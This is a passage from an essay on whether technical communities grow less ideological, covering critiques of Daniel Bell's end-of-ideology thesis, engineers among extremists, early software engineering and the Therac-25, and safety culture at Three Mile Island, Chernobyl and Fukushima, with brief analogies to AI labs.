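The sociologist C. Wright Mills wrote a fierce early reply, *Letter to the New Left* (1960). He argued that the thesis described only "self-selected circles of intellectuals in the richer countries", and that an audience in Latin America, Africa or Asia would laugh at it. He thought these intellectuals had given up on socialism and concluded that all ideology had ended, without examining their own assumptions. He also objected that they carefully balanced facts but refused to connect them to any criticism of society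 as a whole. He therefore called the end of ideology an ideology itself, and said it was also a fashion already on its way out. He expected the next radicals to come from the young intelligentsia.

Some of Mills's criticism is less damaging than it sounds, because he called any politically significant thinking ideological. By that definition nobody could stop having an ideology, so Bell's thesis would be false whatever happened. Mills's prediction about young intellectuals could much more easily have been wrong, and it came true. Students for a Democratic Society, which became the largest radical student organization in the United States, handed out mimeographed copies of his letter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Critic and Crusader*. In his reply, *Vulgar Sociology*, Bell mocked Mills as "a kind of faculty adviser" to the angry young, which turned out to be a fair description of Mills's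 influence.

Wrong's criticism was milder and has aged better. He agreed that class conflict in the West had softened for good and that intellectuals no longer believed in total solutions. But he accused Bell and Lipset of complacency, because they had started to praise moderation for its own sake. Compromise requires opposing demands. He warned that if liberals gave up their principles and their opponents did not, Southern segregationists, who valued moderation much less, would benefit. Leaving politics to the technicians would work only if every group with any power agreed to it. Wrong wanted to keep utopia as a vision of a possible society. He thought the Marxists had not been visionary enough, since they tried to win millions of people over to a new society without thinking about what it would be like.

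### Did the 1960s refute the thesis?

The expectation that educated, well-paid people would lose interest in large causes proved wrong within a few years. Mass movements opposed segregation and the Vietnam War, and students occupied buildings at some of the best universities in the world. Scientists and engineers joined in. In March 1969 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology stopped work for a day to protest against the military use of science, and the Union of Concerned Scientists grew out of that protest.

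Bell denied that he had ever expected this. In *The End of Ideology Revisited* (1988), he complained that his book was better known for its title than its contents. Its subtitle referred to the exhaustion of political ideas in the fifties, and he had written in the book that new ideologies would come from the Third World. The text supports him, and its closing pages even mention a "new Left" with passion and energy but little idea of where it was going. In 1968 he predicted that its own style would destroy Students for a Democratic Society, which broke apart the next year.

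The French sociologist Raymond Aron, who had taken part in the original discussions, gave the fairest verdict in a 1977 essay that Bell quotes. The diagnosis was partly right, because no new system of ideas had appeared that could replace Marxism-Leninism if it died. But the weakening of the last great ideology had encouraged widespread social protest rather than pragmatism. Aron thought the mistake was to confuse ideology as a system of doctrine with ideology as fanaticism, and so to expect the end of one to bring the end of the other.

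Bell's defense is an accurate reading of his book, but it makes his thesis much narrower. If he meant only that one set of ideas was exhausted, the thesis gives no reason to think that engineers or anyone else will stop taking up causes. Staff at a lab might lose interest in AGI and adopt another cause with equal fervor.

The psychologist John Jost attacked a different version of the thesis in a 2006 article, "The End of the End of Ideology". APS's *The End of the End of Ideology* reports a later address he gave under the same title. In it, he described a postwar belief among social scientists that ordinary citizens' opinions were too inconsistent to count as ideological, and that liberals and conservatives barely differed in how they thought. He argued that both claims were wrong. Where Americans place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative strongly predicts how they vote, and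 people at the two ends differ on average in psychological traits such as tolerance of uncertainty.

This is good evidence that ideology in a broad sense is common and has psychological roots, which makes it unlikely to disappear when a country gets richer. It has little bearing on Bell's total ideologies, since a person can reliably vote conservative without wanting to transform anyone's whole way of life. The older research that Jost was answering also gives a reason to doubt that expertise makes people less ideological. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that candidates for Congress had much more consistent opinions than ordinary voters did. If consistency is a sign of ideology, people who know a lot about politics are more ideological than people who know little.

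### Hopes and evidence about engineers

The economist Thorstein Veblen had more to say about engineers than Leuba or Bell did. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), he argued that modern industry had become so interlocked that only engineers understood it as a whole. He said owners and financiers routinely held back production to keep prices up, which he called sabotage. Engineers, in his view, cared about whether things worked, and he hoped they would see that they had no stake in this arrangement and could run industry better themselves. He imagined a "soviet of technicians" taking charge, although he thought it a remote prospect in America.

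Veblen therefore counted on engineers to be disinterested and to carry out a revolution, an odd combination compared with the usual forecast. Most engineers were neither disinterested nor revolutionary, and kept working for the companies he wanted them to replace. In the 1930s, a minority took up something like his program under Howard Scott, who had known Veblen in New York. Scott's Technocracy movement made it a doctrine that technical people stand above ideology. It proposed to abolish prices and distribute goods by measuring energy, and its members began wearing a uniform of gray suits and saluting Scott.

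Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found in *Engineers of Jihad* that engineers are heavily overrepresented among Islamist radicals. Their first sample included 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world, and they learned what 178 of them had studied. Of those, 78, or 44 percent, had studied engineering, compared with about 18 percent of male students in the countries concerned. The proportion was even higher in a smaller group of extremists based in the West. Among Palestinian fighters, engineers made up 38 percent of those in the Islamist movement Hamas but only 11.7 percent of those in its secular rival Fatah, according to figures from the book that Cherif (2016) cites in a review.

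By contrast, Gambetta and Hertog found almost no engineers in left-wing groups such as the German Red Army Faction, the Italian Red Brigades and the Japanese Red Army, even though many of their members had been to university. Left-wing groups in Turkey and Iran were exceptions. Several kinds of far-right groups included engineers, but only in small numbers. In Germany and Austria, for example, engineers were 6 of the 29 right-wing extremists known to have had higher education.

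Hertog and Gambetta attribute the presence of engineers in terrorist groups to a combination of frustrated ambition and personality. Engineers in many Muslim countries had worked hard for a prestigious degree and then could not find the careers they expected. Saudi Arabia, where engineers had good job prospects, fits this explanation well, because only one of the nine Saudis whose subject was known had studied engineering. On personality, the two told Good Authority that surveys from several countries show engineering graduates are on average more easily disgusted, more attached to their own group and more in need of clear answers than other graduates. Those traits suit ideologies that promise order and purity. At an event described in Carnegie's *Engineers of Jihad* (2009), Hertog rejected the explanation that terrorists recruit engineers to build bombs, because most members never need such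 skills and the technology is usually simple.

The evidence that engineers are overrepresented is stronger than the evidence for why. Even if nobody with an unknown background in the first sample was an engineer, engineers would still make up 19 percent of it, compared with about 3.5 percent of working men in those countries. On the causes, Cherif thinks the personality surveys were of limited reach. VoegelinView's *Engineers of Jihad* argues that "frustration" is so broad a term that it could cover both underqualified and overqualified people. Crace (2017), in *Engineers of Jihad*, objects that Gambetta and Hertog rely too heavily on one correlation and neglect the radicals' own religious beliefs.

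Even if both explanations are right, violent extremists are a tiny fraction of engineers, so the figures don't describe the typical engineer. But they are evidence against the idea that training in calculation protects people from ideology, since these men studied mathematics and mechanics for thousands of hours and still joined a movement that demanded total commitment. Ordinary engineers have political views too, though theirs differ on average from other people's. In a 1984 survey of American academics, almost 58 percent of the men in engineering called themselves conservative, compared with less than 19 percent of those in the social sciences.

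Many engineers nevertheless think of their work as free of politics, a belief the sociologist Erin Cech calls depoliticization. In her account, engineers learn to treat social and political questions as a distraction from "real" technical work. A colleague who asks whom a bridge or a database will harm then seems to be changing the subject. Cech calls this belief an ideology, although it does not quite fit the neutral definition because it is about what engineering is and includes no plan to change the world. It can still keep such plans from being examined, since a team that regards its goals as purely technical has no reason to argue about whether they are good.

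Cech also provides some of the best evidence for the forecast that technical training makes people more sober. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), she followed more than 300 students at four American colleges and found that their concern for public welfare declined during their engineering degrees. They came to place less importance on their ethical responsibilities and on understanding the consequences of technology. The study covered only four colleges, and people's priorities may change again once they start work. But if the pattern is general, training can weaken both a sense of larger purpose and the concern for consequences that INSAG wanted every nuclear worker to have.

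## Early computing: a profession that was expected to settle down

In 1968 a group of computer specialists set out to turn programming into a branch of engineering. Programmers have had almost sixty years since then to settle down, so they are a good test of the forecast. We can ask whether they acquired the routines of an engineering profession and whether they gave up larger causes.

### The conference at Garmisch

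In October 1968 the NATO Science Committee brought more than fifty specialists from eleven countries to Garmisch, Germany, to discuss why large programs were so hard to write. *The 1968/69 NATO Software Engineering Reports* (Randell, 1996) credits the German computer scientist Fritz Bauer with the idea of calling the subject "software engineering", a term hardly anyone used at the time. The organizers meant it as a provocation. According to *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), it implied that programmers needed the kind of theory and practical discipline that other engineers already had.

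Many participants agreed that they lacked both. IBM had spent at least 5,000 person-years on its operating system OS/360. One participant said that programmers built systems the way the Wright brothers built airplanes, by putting the whole thing together, pushing it off a cliff, letting it crash and starting again. Doug McIlroy of Bell Labs compared hardware makers to industrialists and programmers to "crofters" (small tenant farmers), and wanted to mass-produce software components. Others thought this was too gloomy. One said that 99 percent of computers worked tolerably well, and another saw no crisis in payroll programs, only in very large systems.

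Historians disagree about how much the conference mattered. In *Dijkstra's Crisis*, Haigh (2010) criticizes the historian Nathan Ensmenger and others for treating the conference as a turning point for ordinary business programming. No manager of such work attended, and 28 of the 53 full participants had contributed to a single research project, the programming language Algol. Haigh argues that the phrase "software crisis" caught on mainly after 1972, when the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra used it in a lecture. Dijkstra wanted a small elite of "mathematical engineers" to replace the mass of mediocre programmers. Hellige (2006) calls the usual description of the crisis "greatly exaggerated".

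If they are right, a few researchers wanted programming to become a sober engineering discipline and campaigned for it fervently, but most programmers had never promised anything of the kind. The researchers' disappointment is therefore weaker evidence against the general forecast than it first appears.

### The attempt to certify programmers

Business programmers had already tried certification instead. In 1962 the Data Processing Management Association, an American body that had grown out of an accountants' society, introduced an examination for a Certificate in Data Processing. Almost 7,000 people had taken it by the end of 1965. Then the association began to enforce its requirement for college-level courses, and applications fell by more than 85 percent. It relaxed the rule and won back almost 3,000 applicants for 1968, but the numbers soon leveled off while the industry kept growing.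 In 1970 it announced that candidates would need a bachelor's degree, which many members of its own certification council did not have.

The Association for Computing Machinery, a more academic society, made things worse by objecting to any use of the word "professional" for the certificate. Its leaders thought programmers should resemble research scientists, whereas their rivals had certified accountants in mind. But the certificate's main weakness was that employers did not trust it, because it tested familiarity with data processing, not the ability to write a good program. Managers also worried that if programming became a recognized profession, programmers would demand higher pay and change jobs more often.

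Science for the People's *Pushing Professionalism* argued that the push for professional status came from employers and that programmers themselves seemed largely indifferent to it. In one survey from the late 1960s, only 13 percent of data-processing staff belonged to any professional society. The trade newsletter EDP Analyzer (1976) was more hopeful, because eight societies had founded a joint certification institute and several state legislatures were considering licensing bills. Neither development led to a license that most programmers were required to hold.

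*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) predicted that more accidents like those it studied would make certification "inevitable". The forecast was reasonable, but American programmers still generally don't need a license. The Register's *Cold War comfort on software engineering's birthday* (2008) reported that after forty years there was still no formal qualification of "software engineer". The article omitted Texas, which began licensing software engineers in 1998, although few people took up the license. American licensing boards introduced a national examination in 2013 but dropped it after it attracted 81 candidates in five sittings.

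Programmers did acquire many of the habits of engineers, including degree courses, code review, automated tests and, in aviation and medicine, strict standards. *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, by one of the editors of the 1968 report, looks back on a packaged-software industry that did not exist at the time of the conference and has since done very well. Some large custom-built systems still have the problems that people complained about at Garmisch. Programming became a sober discipline in places, mostly where a customer or regulator insisted on it, and people can still write software for a living without any credential.

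### The cause that grew up beside it

Two months after Garmisch, the American engineer Douglas Engelbart showed an audience in San Francisco a computer with a mouse, linked documents and a screen that two people in different places could work on together. In a 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he had argued that humanity's problems were becoming more complex and urgent faster than people's ability to solve them was growing, and that computers could raise that ability. This was an ideology in the neutral sense, because Engelbart had a view of how the world should change and devoted his career to it.

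Engelbart wanted people to learn demanding new ways of working, but the industry adopted his inventions mostly without that program. Companies used the mouse to make computers easy to use, and hundreds of millions of people now use his devices without having heard of his cause. Several of his engineers moved to Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, and his sponsors withdrew during the 1970s.

The journalist Steven Levy described another set of beliefs, the hacker ethic, in *Hackers* (1984). From the late 1950s, programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held that everyone should have unlimited access to computers, that information should be free, that authority deserved mistrust and that computers could change life for the better. They also thought people should judge programmers by the quality of their programs, not by degrees or titles. Anyone who believed this had little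 reason to want a certificate, though employers' indifference probably did more than the hacker ethic to defeat certification.

Levy thought commerce was weakening the ethic, and he ended his book with Richard Stallman, an MIT programmer he called the last of the true hackers. Stallman was then starting the free software movement, which later recruited programmers all over the world. The ethic had faded in the laboratory where Levy found it, but it revived among people who had never worked there.

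Turner (2017), in *Don't Be Evil*, traces Silicon Valley's faith in technology to the communes of the 1960s. He separates the New Left, which used politics to change politics, from the communalists, who distrusted politics and put their hopes in tools, small communities and a change of consciousness. His earlier book, *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, presents Stewart Brand as the main link between the communes and the computer industry. Brand helped film Engelbart's demonstration, began publishing the *Whole Earth Catalog* of useful tools the same year, and later co-founded an early online community. By this account, the belief came largely from outside the technology. Programmers at insurance companies, for example, could work with computers without expecting them to bring about a new kind of society.

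In their 1995 essay "The Californian Ideology", the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron argued that the mixture combined the hippies' love of freedom with a belief in free markets, and that both rested on a conviction that technology would create a good society by itself. They objected that its adherents forgot how much public money had gone into computing and how many people the new economy left out. But they drew heavily on *Wired* magazine and its editors' favorite thinkers, so their essay is better evidence of what the industry's promoters wrote than of what its engineers believed.

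### What technologists told a sociologist

The cultural sociologist Stef Aupers conducted about 40 interviews in Silicon Valley in 2001. His *The Force Is Great* focuses on about 20 people who called themselves technopagans. Most were programmers or other computer specialists, and they combined their work with modern pagan religion. Mark Pesce, who had developed a language for building three-dimensional spaces on the web, said that designing virtual worlds had gradually led him to think in magical terms. René Vega, a programmer at Apple, recalled that programs had been simple fifteen years earlier. Now he assembled parts that he had tested one by one, and the whole did things that nobody had specified. He called this "profoundly spiritual". Another programmer described a "Frankenstein fear" just before running new code, when all she could do was hope and pray.

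To explain this, Aupers borrows an idea from the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski, who studied fishing in the Trobriand Islands. The islanders relied on skill in the shallow lagoon, where they knew every obstacle, and turned to magic on the open sea. Aupers argues that programmers likewise turn to magic when a system becomes too complex to predict. This is a problem for Weber, whose streetcar passenger could ignore how the machine worked because some expert surely understood it. Aupers's explanation is plausible, but it rests on the believers' own accounts. Many other programmers must have faced equally baffling systems and felt only irritation, and Aupers did not compare the two groups.

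Much of what the technopagans believed was not ideology in the neutral sense either, because believing that a program has a soul does not involve a plan to change the world. Others in the same fieldwork had larger hopes. In his essay for The Immanent Frame, Aupers recalls a programmer who called himself Reason and said that everyone who wanted to become a god would become one.

The technopagans were not typical. Aupers selected them because they most sharply challenged the idea that technology and magic exclude each other, and he now concedes that the evidence on techno-religion is "overly anecdotal". He also cites a 1985 survey in which 16 percent of American neopagans worked in computing, but this does not show that many programmers were neopagans. If there were 100,000 neopagans in the country, 16,000 of them would have worked with computers. The industry employed more than half a million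 programmers and systems analysts, so neopagans would have made up about 3 percent at most.

Other accounts also focus on people who are easy to notice. Labowe-Stoll, in *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*, collects the hopes of founders such as Marvin Minsky, who asked whether people should turn themselves into robots and "stop dying". The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Putting California Buddhism to Work in Silicon Valley* notes that Carolyn Chen's study of religion at work, *Work Pray Code*, covers only the highest tiers of employees. Nordmedia Network's *Who Are the People Behind the Algorithms?* describes interviews with 39 programmers of various kinds, some of whom had gone freelance because the industry's aim had shifted from doing good to making money. That suggests some people outside the elite were committed too, but 39 interviews cannot show how common this was.

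Nobody asked programmers the same questions every few decades, as James Leuba did with scientists, so nobody can say whether the share of believers rose or fell. Most programmers probably treated their work as a job, while a minority kept finding new causes. That minority matters out of proportion to its size because it included people who founded laboratories, ran magazines and started movements.

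### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 fits poorly with the idea that larger causes make engineers careless and that people without one are therefore safer. It was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company whose main business was nuclear reactors. Leveson and Turner reconstructed how it gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

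The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Making X-rays required a beam about 100 times stronger, which had to pass through a metal target and a filter before it reached the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place, and if the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a dangerous dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate electrical circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software that one programmer had written over several years, partly from older code.

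In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She noticed, corrected the entry and started the treatment. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it could miss a correction made in that time. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, along with a reading that indicated an underdose. She was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had already felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. Later simulations put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later. Another patient at the same clinic received an overdose in April and died within three weeks.

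AECL had been extremely confident. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, the company blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It changed the design and claimed safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, asked about a patient's strange burns, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused them. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the claimed improvement was one reason the staff had believed AECL.

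Fritz Hager, the physicist in Tyler, exposed the fault after the second overdose. He and the operator practiced her keystrokes until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. The Therac-20 had the same error. At the University of Chicago, students who made a lot of typing mistakes had been triggering it for years, but it only blew fuses because the old hardware protections kept the beam from turning on.

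The contributing factors Leveson and Turner list include poor follow-up of reported incidents, too much confidence in software, weak programming practices and unrealistic risk estimates. They had little access to AECL's internal records and learned nothing about the programmer's background, so they could not rule out private convictions, but nothing in their account suggests that anyone at AECL was trying to save the world. A good safety record and ordinary faith in its own product were enough to make the company dismiss contrary evidence, much as Shils thought ideologues do. Thirty years later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that many hardware engineers still placed great confidence in software.

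### The Space Shuttle's software group

The programmers who wrote the Space Shuttle's onboard software, first at IBM and later at Lockheed Martin, knew what their work was for. One veteran told the journalist Charles Fishman that if the software was not perfect, people he sat in meetings with might die. Fishman's 1996 article for *Fast Company*, "They Write the Right Stuff", reported that the last three versions of the program, each about 420,000 lines long, had one error apiece, and the last eleven had 17 in total. That is roughly one error for every 270,000 lines delivered, though successive versions shared most of their code and the count excludes undiscovered errors. Fishman's figure for a commercial program of similar complexity was 5,000 errors.

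The group achieved this through detailed specifications and rivalry between teams. A change that let the Shuttle navigate by satellite affected about 6,400 lines of code, and its specifications ran to 2,500 pages. One team wrote the code and a separate team tried to find fault with it. When someone found an error, the staff corrected it, then worked out which step of their process had let it through and searched for similar errors elsewhere. They blamed the process rather than the person, which made mistakes easier to admit. They also worked regular hours in plain offices. The group's members were sober engineers in almost every respect, but they cared intensely about the purpose of the work.

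That purpose does not explain the results. The group had about 260 people and some $35 million a year to maintain one program for one customer, while AECL had relied on a single programmer. A second team checking the code might well have caught AECL's error, even if nobody's attitude to the job had changed. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, provided a fairer comparison, between groups that served the same mission. He judged the software group's checking system and attitude to be of the highest quality, but found that standards had slipped in the work on the engines and the booster rockets. He also reported that managers had suggested cutting back the software tests because they were expensive and had gone so well.

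These two cases show that people can be reckless without a cause and careful with one. Because they were picked for their contrast, they cannot show whether a sense of mission makes engineers safer on average. An independent check made a visible difference in both. The locks on the Therac-20 protected patients from a programmer's mistake, and the Shuttle's second team caught errors that the programmers who wrote the code had missed.

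## Nuclear energy: faith in the technology and respect for its danger

After the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, official investigators asked what the people in charge had believed about the danger. Nobody has investigated programmers' beliefs on nearly the same scale, so nuclear energy provides better evidence about how conviction affects safety. The nuclear power industry also grew out of the wartime bomb project, an early example of a mission that continued after its original reason was gone.

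### A mission that outlived its reason

Many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, was one of them. *Rotblat Account*, written forty years later, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting the Germans. By the end of the year it was evident that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to leave.

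The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded with a dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily disproved the accusation, and the chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Officially, Rotblat left because he was worried about his wife in Poland. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

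Rotblat later wondered why the others had stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all of these people part of a minority with a social conscience. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

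The colleagues who pointed to Japan had replaced one mission with another, while the curious and the ambitious did not need one. The project's survival after the German threat ended is therefore only modest evidence that belief lasts, and it also suggests that a large project can continue with very little belief once it is under way. Rotblat relied on memory and private conversations, and had spent the intervening decades campaigning against nuclear weapons, so his estimate of how many people fell into each group is rough.

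Rotblat explained his own delay in remarks quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*. He said he had long doubted that his work was justified but could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. Fear of a rival is hard to dispel because it takes proof that the rival has stopped. AI labs that justify their speed by pointing to less careful competitors rely on the same kind of reason. Rotblat got his proof, but the ban on discussing it kept him from trying to persuade anyone else.

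### The promises of the 1950s and Weinberg's bargain

According to an article from the International Atomic Energy Agency, people associated radioactivity with both technological utopia and universal doom decades before anyone discovered fission. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Congress allowed private utilities to own reactors that year, and in 1957 it had the government insure the utilities against damage claims.

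The American physicist Alvin Weinberg shared these hopes. He directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee from 1955 to 1973 and helped invent the light-water reactor, the type most power plants use. Energy from Thorium's *Quotes from Alvin Weinberg’s autobiography* (2022) quotes him recalling that he became "obsessed with the idea that humankind's whole future depended on the breeder", a reactor that makes more fuel than it burns. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, credits him with coining the term "technological fix" for engineering that gets around social problems. Weinberg had an ideology in the neutral sense, but unusually for a promoter, he also insisted on acknowledging the technology's dangers.

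In 1972 Weinberg wrote that nuclear people had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. They offered an almost inexhaustible source of energy, and in return they demanded "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people were not used to. He later explained the physical reason for this demand in *Nuclear Energy*. A large reactor contains about 15 billion curies of radioactivity, roughly as much as comes from the natural decay of all the uranium dissolved in the oceans. Nobody can turn this radioactivity off, and a week after shutdown the fuel may still produce 8,500 kilowatts of heat, so someone has to keep cooling it.

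About a year before Three Mile Island, Weinberg's *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future* called for isolated sites, strong security, companies certain to outlive their reactors, and a professional cadre with more dedication than ordinary power plants require. He accepted wartime-style restrictions on the freedom of the perhaps 200,000 people who would work at these sites. He reasoned that if each reactor had one chance in 20,000 of a meltdown per year, a world with 10,000 reactors would average one every two years, which he thought the public would not tolerate.

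For the first generation of reactors, however, he asked for much less. American uranium would fuel 600 to 900 of them for 30 years each. At the same odds, that meant about one meltdown in total, and he expected better technology to prevent it. After Three Mile Island, he admitted that he had been "comfortable" with the industry's record. Light-water power reactors outside the communist countries had run for 500 reactor-years without a meltdown, or about 1,500 including the US Navy's reactors.

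That record was too short to be very reassuring. In the best-known study of the risk, Norman Rasmussen of MIT had estimated the chance of a meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one in 2,000 if he was off by a factor of ten. If the true figure had been one in 1,000, twice the higher of those two, the chance of 1,500 reactor-years without a meltdown would still have been $e^{-1.5}$, or about 22 percent.

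The companies that ran the plants had become sober, as the forecasts about technical communities predict. Weinberg complained that utility executives mistakenly regarded a nuclear plant as "just another generating station". They set pay accordingly. A Boeing 747 pilot earned about half as much as the president of his airline, while the superintendent of a nuclear plant earned about a fifth as much as the president of his company. Weinberg thought the industry had too little sense of being special. He may have overvalued elites, having spent his career in one, but his complaint is a serious objection to the idea that a dangerous technology becomes safer when its operators start to find it ordinary.

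The larger hopes survived among enthusiasts. Nuclear Green (2010), an advocate's blog, quotes the Faustian bargain to reject it, arguing that the molten-salt reactor developed under Weinberg at Oak Ridge had made the bargain potentially obsolete. Weinberg had long promoted that reactor himself, but he still thought society would have to keep watch.

### Three Mile Island: a belief that grew on a clean record

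On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure in the cooling system and then stuck. A light in the control room showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close. Water escaped for more than two hours. The emergency cooling came on automatically, but the operators cut it back because they thought the system was getting too full. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The reactor was badly damaged, although very little radiation escaped.

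The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had responded correctly. It traced their failure partly to the belief that nuclear plants were safe enough, which "grew into a conviction" after years of operation without evidence of harm to the public.

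That conviction influenced what engineers studied. They concentrated on what they considered the worst equipment failure, the break of a huge pipe, and assumed that if they could handle that, they need not worry about smaller accidents. But a small leak develops slowly and depends on the operators, while a large break requires such a fast response that machines have to make it. Roger Mattson, an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, testified that the "mindset" had been to regard the operator as "a force for good". Analysts therefore hardly considered what would happen if operators made a situation worse.

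The commission also found causes that had little to do with belief. Some key indicators were in places where operators could not see them, and no instrument directly showed that the cooling water was turning to steam. The regulator let applicants analyze one failure at a time, put off problems by labeling them "generic", and seldom used its limited power to impose fines. Congress had split the regulator off from the Atomic Energy Commission to separate regulation from promotion, but some of its senior staff kept the old promotional attitude. The way states set electricity rates also sometimes discouraged utilities from proposing safety improvements.

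Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, warned that operators had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling during a similar incident at another plant. He urged the company in the strongest terms to send out clear instructions, but none followed. The general conviction may explain why so few people looked for this kind of problem, but the engineer who found it was ignored because the system was badly organized.

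Witnesses also have a motive to talk about mindset after an accident, since it sounds better than negligence. Still, the regulator's priorities before the accident fit the account of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The commission wanted the industry to replace its faith in the technology with a conviction that nuclear power is by its nature potentially dangerous. It thought that companies had come to confuse obeying the rules with being safe, and that only "an absorbing concern with safety" would produce safety.

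### Chernobyl: operators who did not know what to fear

Soviet leaders had their own reason for confidence. After Three Mile Island, Anatoly Aleksandrov, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, said in *Pravda* that such an accident could happen only in a capitalist country, where profit matters more than safety. He also directed the institute responsible for the science behind the RBMK, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl during a safety test in April 1986.

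The RBMK had a dangerous design. In most Western reactors, the water that cools the fuel also slows the neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. The RBMK used graphite to slow the neutrons, and its water absorbed some of them. Steam bubbles therefore sped the reaction up, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* explained. The control rods had an even worse flaw. When operators inserted fully withdrawn rods to shut the reactor down, the rods could briefly increase the reaction in part of the core.

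Nuclear Engineering International describes how the Soviet scientist Valery Legasov presented the official account of the Chernobyl disaster in Vienna in 1986. He held that the drawbacks of the reactor's design could not have led to disaster without flagrant violations by the operators. INSAG, the IAEA's safety advisory group, largely accepted this in its first report, which introduced the term "safety culture" and put too much of the blame on the operators.

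INSAG revised its findings in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). According to BTW Media, INSAG still criticized the operators but gave more weight to the unsafe design, inadequate analysis and disclosure, and weak regulation. Aerossurance's *Chernobyl* adds that nobody had told the plant's staff how hazardous the reactor was at low power, and that some of the operating principles they supposedly violated had never existed. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, was still dissatisfied and argued in *Nuclear Engineering International* that investigators were repeating an error about how the coolant boiled, which he had pointed out in 1987. Dyatlov had an interest in blaming the design, but INSAG had by then moved a long way toward his view.

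The revised report, as quoted in rstuartcih's *Safety Culture in the News* (2019), concluded that the accident "flowed from a deficient safety culture" in the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organizations as well as at the plant. This is fair, but so broad that it explains little. If culture includes the control rods, the regulator and the secrecy, blaming it comes close to saying that everything went wrong. Legasov later gave a more specific explanation. In a passage quoted by IChemE, he called the accident the inevitable outcome of the Soviet economic system and blamed neglect by scientific managers and designers. Aleksandrov had been wrong to think that pressure to produce required a profit motive.

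More fearful operators might have abandoned the test when the reactor became hard to control. But they could not have guessed that the shutdown button might make things worse. Respect for danger would have helped most among the designers, who could have changed the rods and warned everyone else.

### Fukushima: a belief that was costly to question

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut power to its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, blamed a widespread assumption that Japanese plants were "so safe that an accident of this magnitude was simply unthinkable" (World Nuclear News, *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano*, 2015). Operators accepted this assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it.

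Eleven experts working for the agency studied how this assumption lasted. Haage and Heppell-Masys (2016) report in *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* that the organizations involved reinforced one another's assumptions. For example, an operator could take the regulator's silence as reassurance while the regulator took comfort from the operator's confidence, even if both were honest.

Ten years after the Fukushima accident, the political scientist Kazuto Suzuki reviewed the Japanese investigations in *Creating the "shape of this country"*. One inquiry described an "absolute safety myth" with two layers. The top layer was a social taboo against discussing the risk of a nuclear disaster, and beneath it were the interests of the companies, officials and others who promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary commission found that regulators and operators had loudly guaranteed the safety of the plants,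 which gave both a reason to avoid any finding that might lead to shutdowns or lawsuits. The commission called this "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry had gained control of its regulators.

The plant's owner, TEPCO, knew of research on tsunami risk and did not deal with it properly, so the danger was not literally unthinkable. Some people probably believed the myth, while others may have known better but feared the consequences of saying so. A public guarantee of safety makes later improvements awkward, since each one invites the question of why the plant was running without it. The IAEA also found more ordinary faults, including weaknesses in the plant's design and a regulatory system in which it was often unclear who had authority. A stronger regulator might have required better flood defenses whatever TEPCO's managers privately believed.

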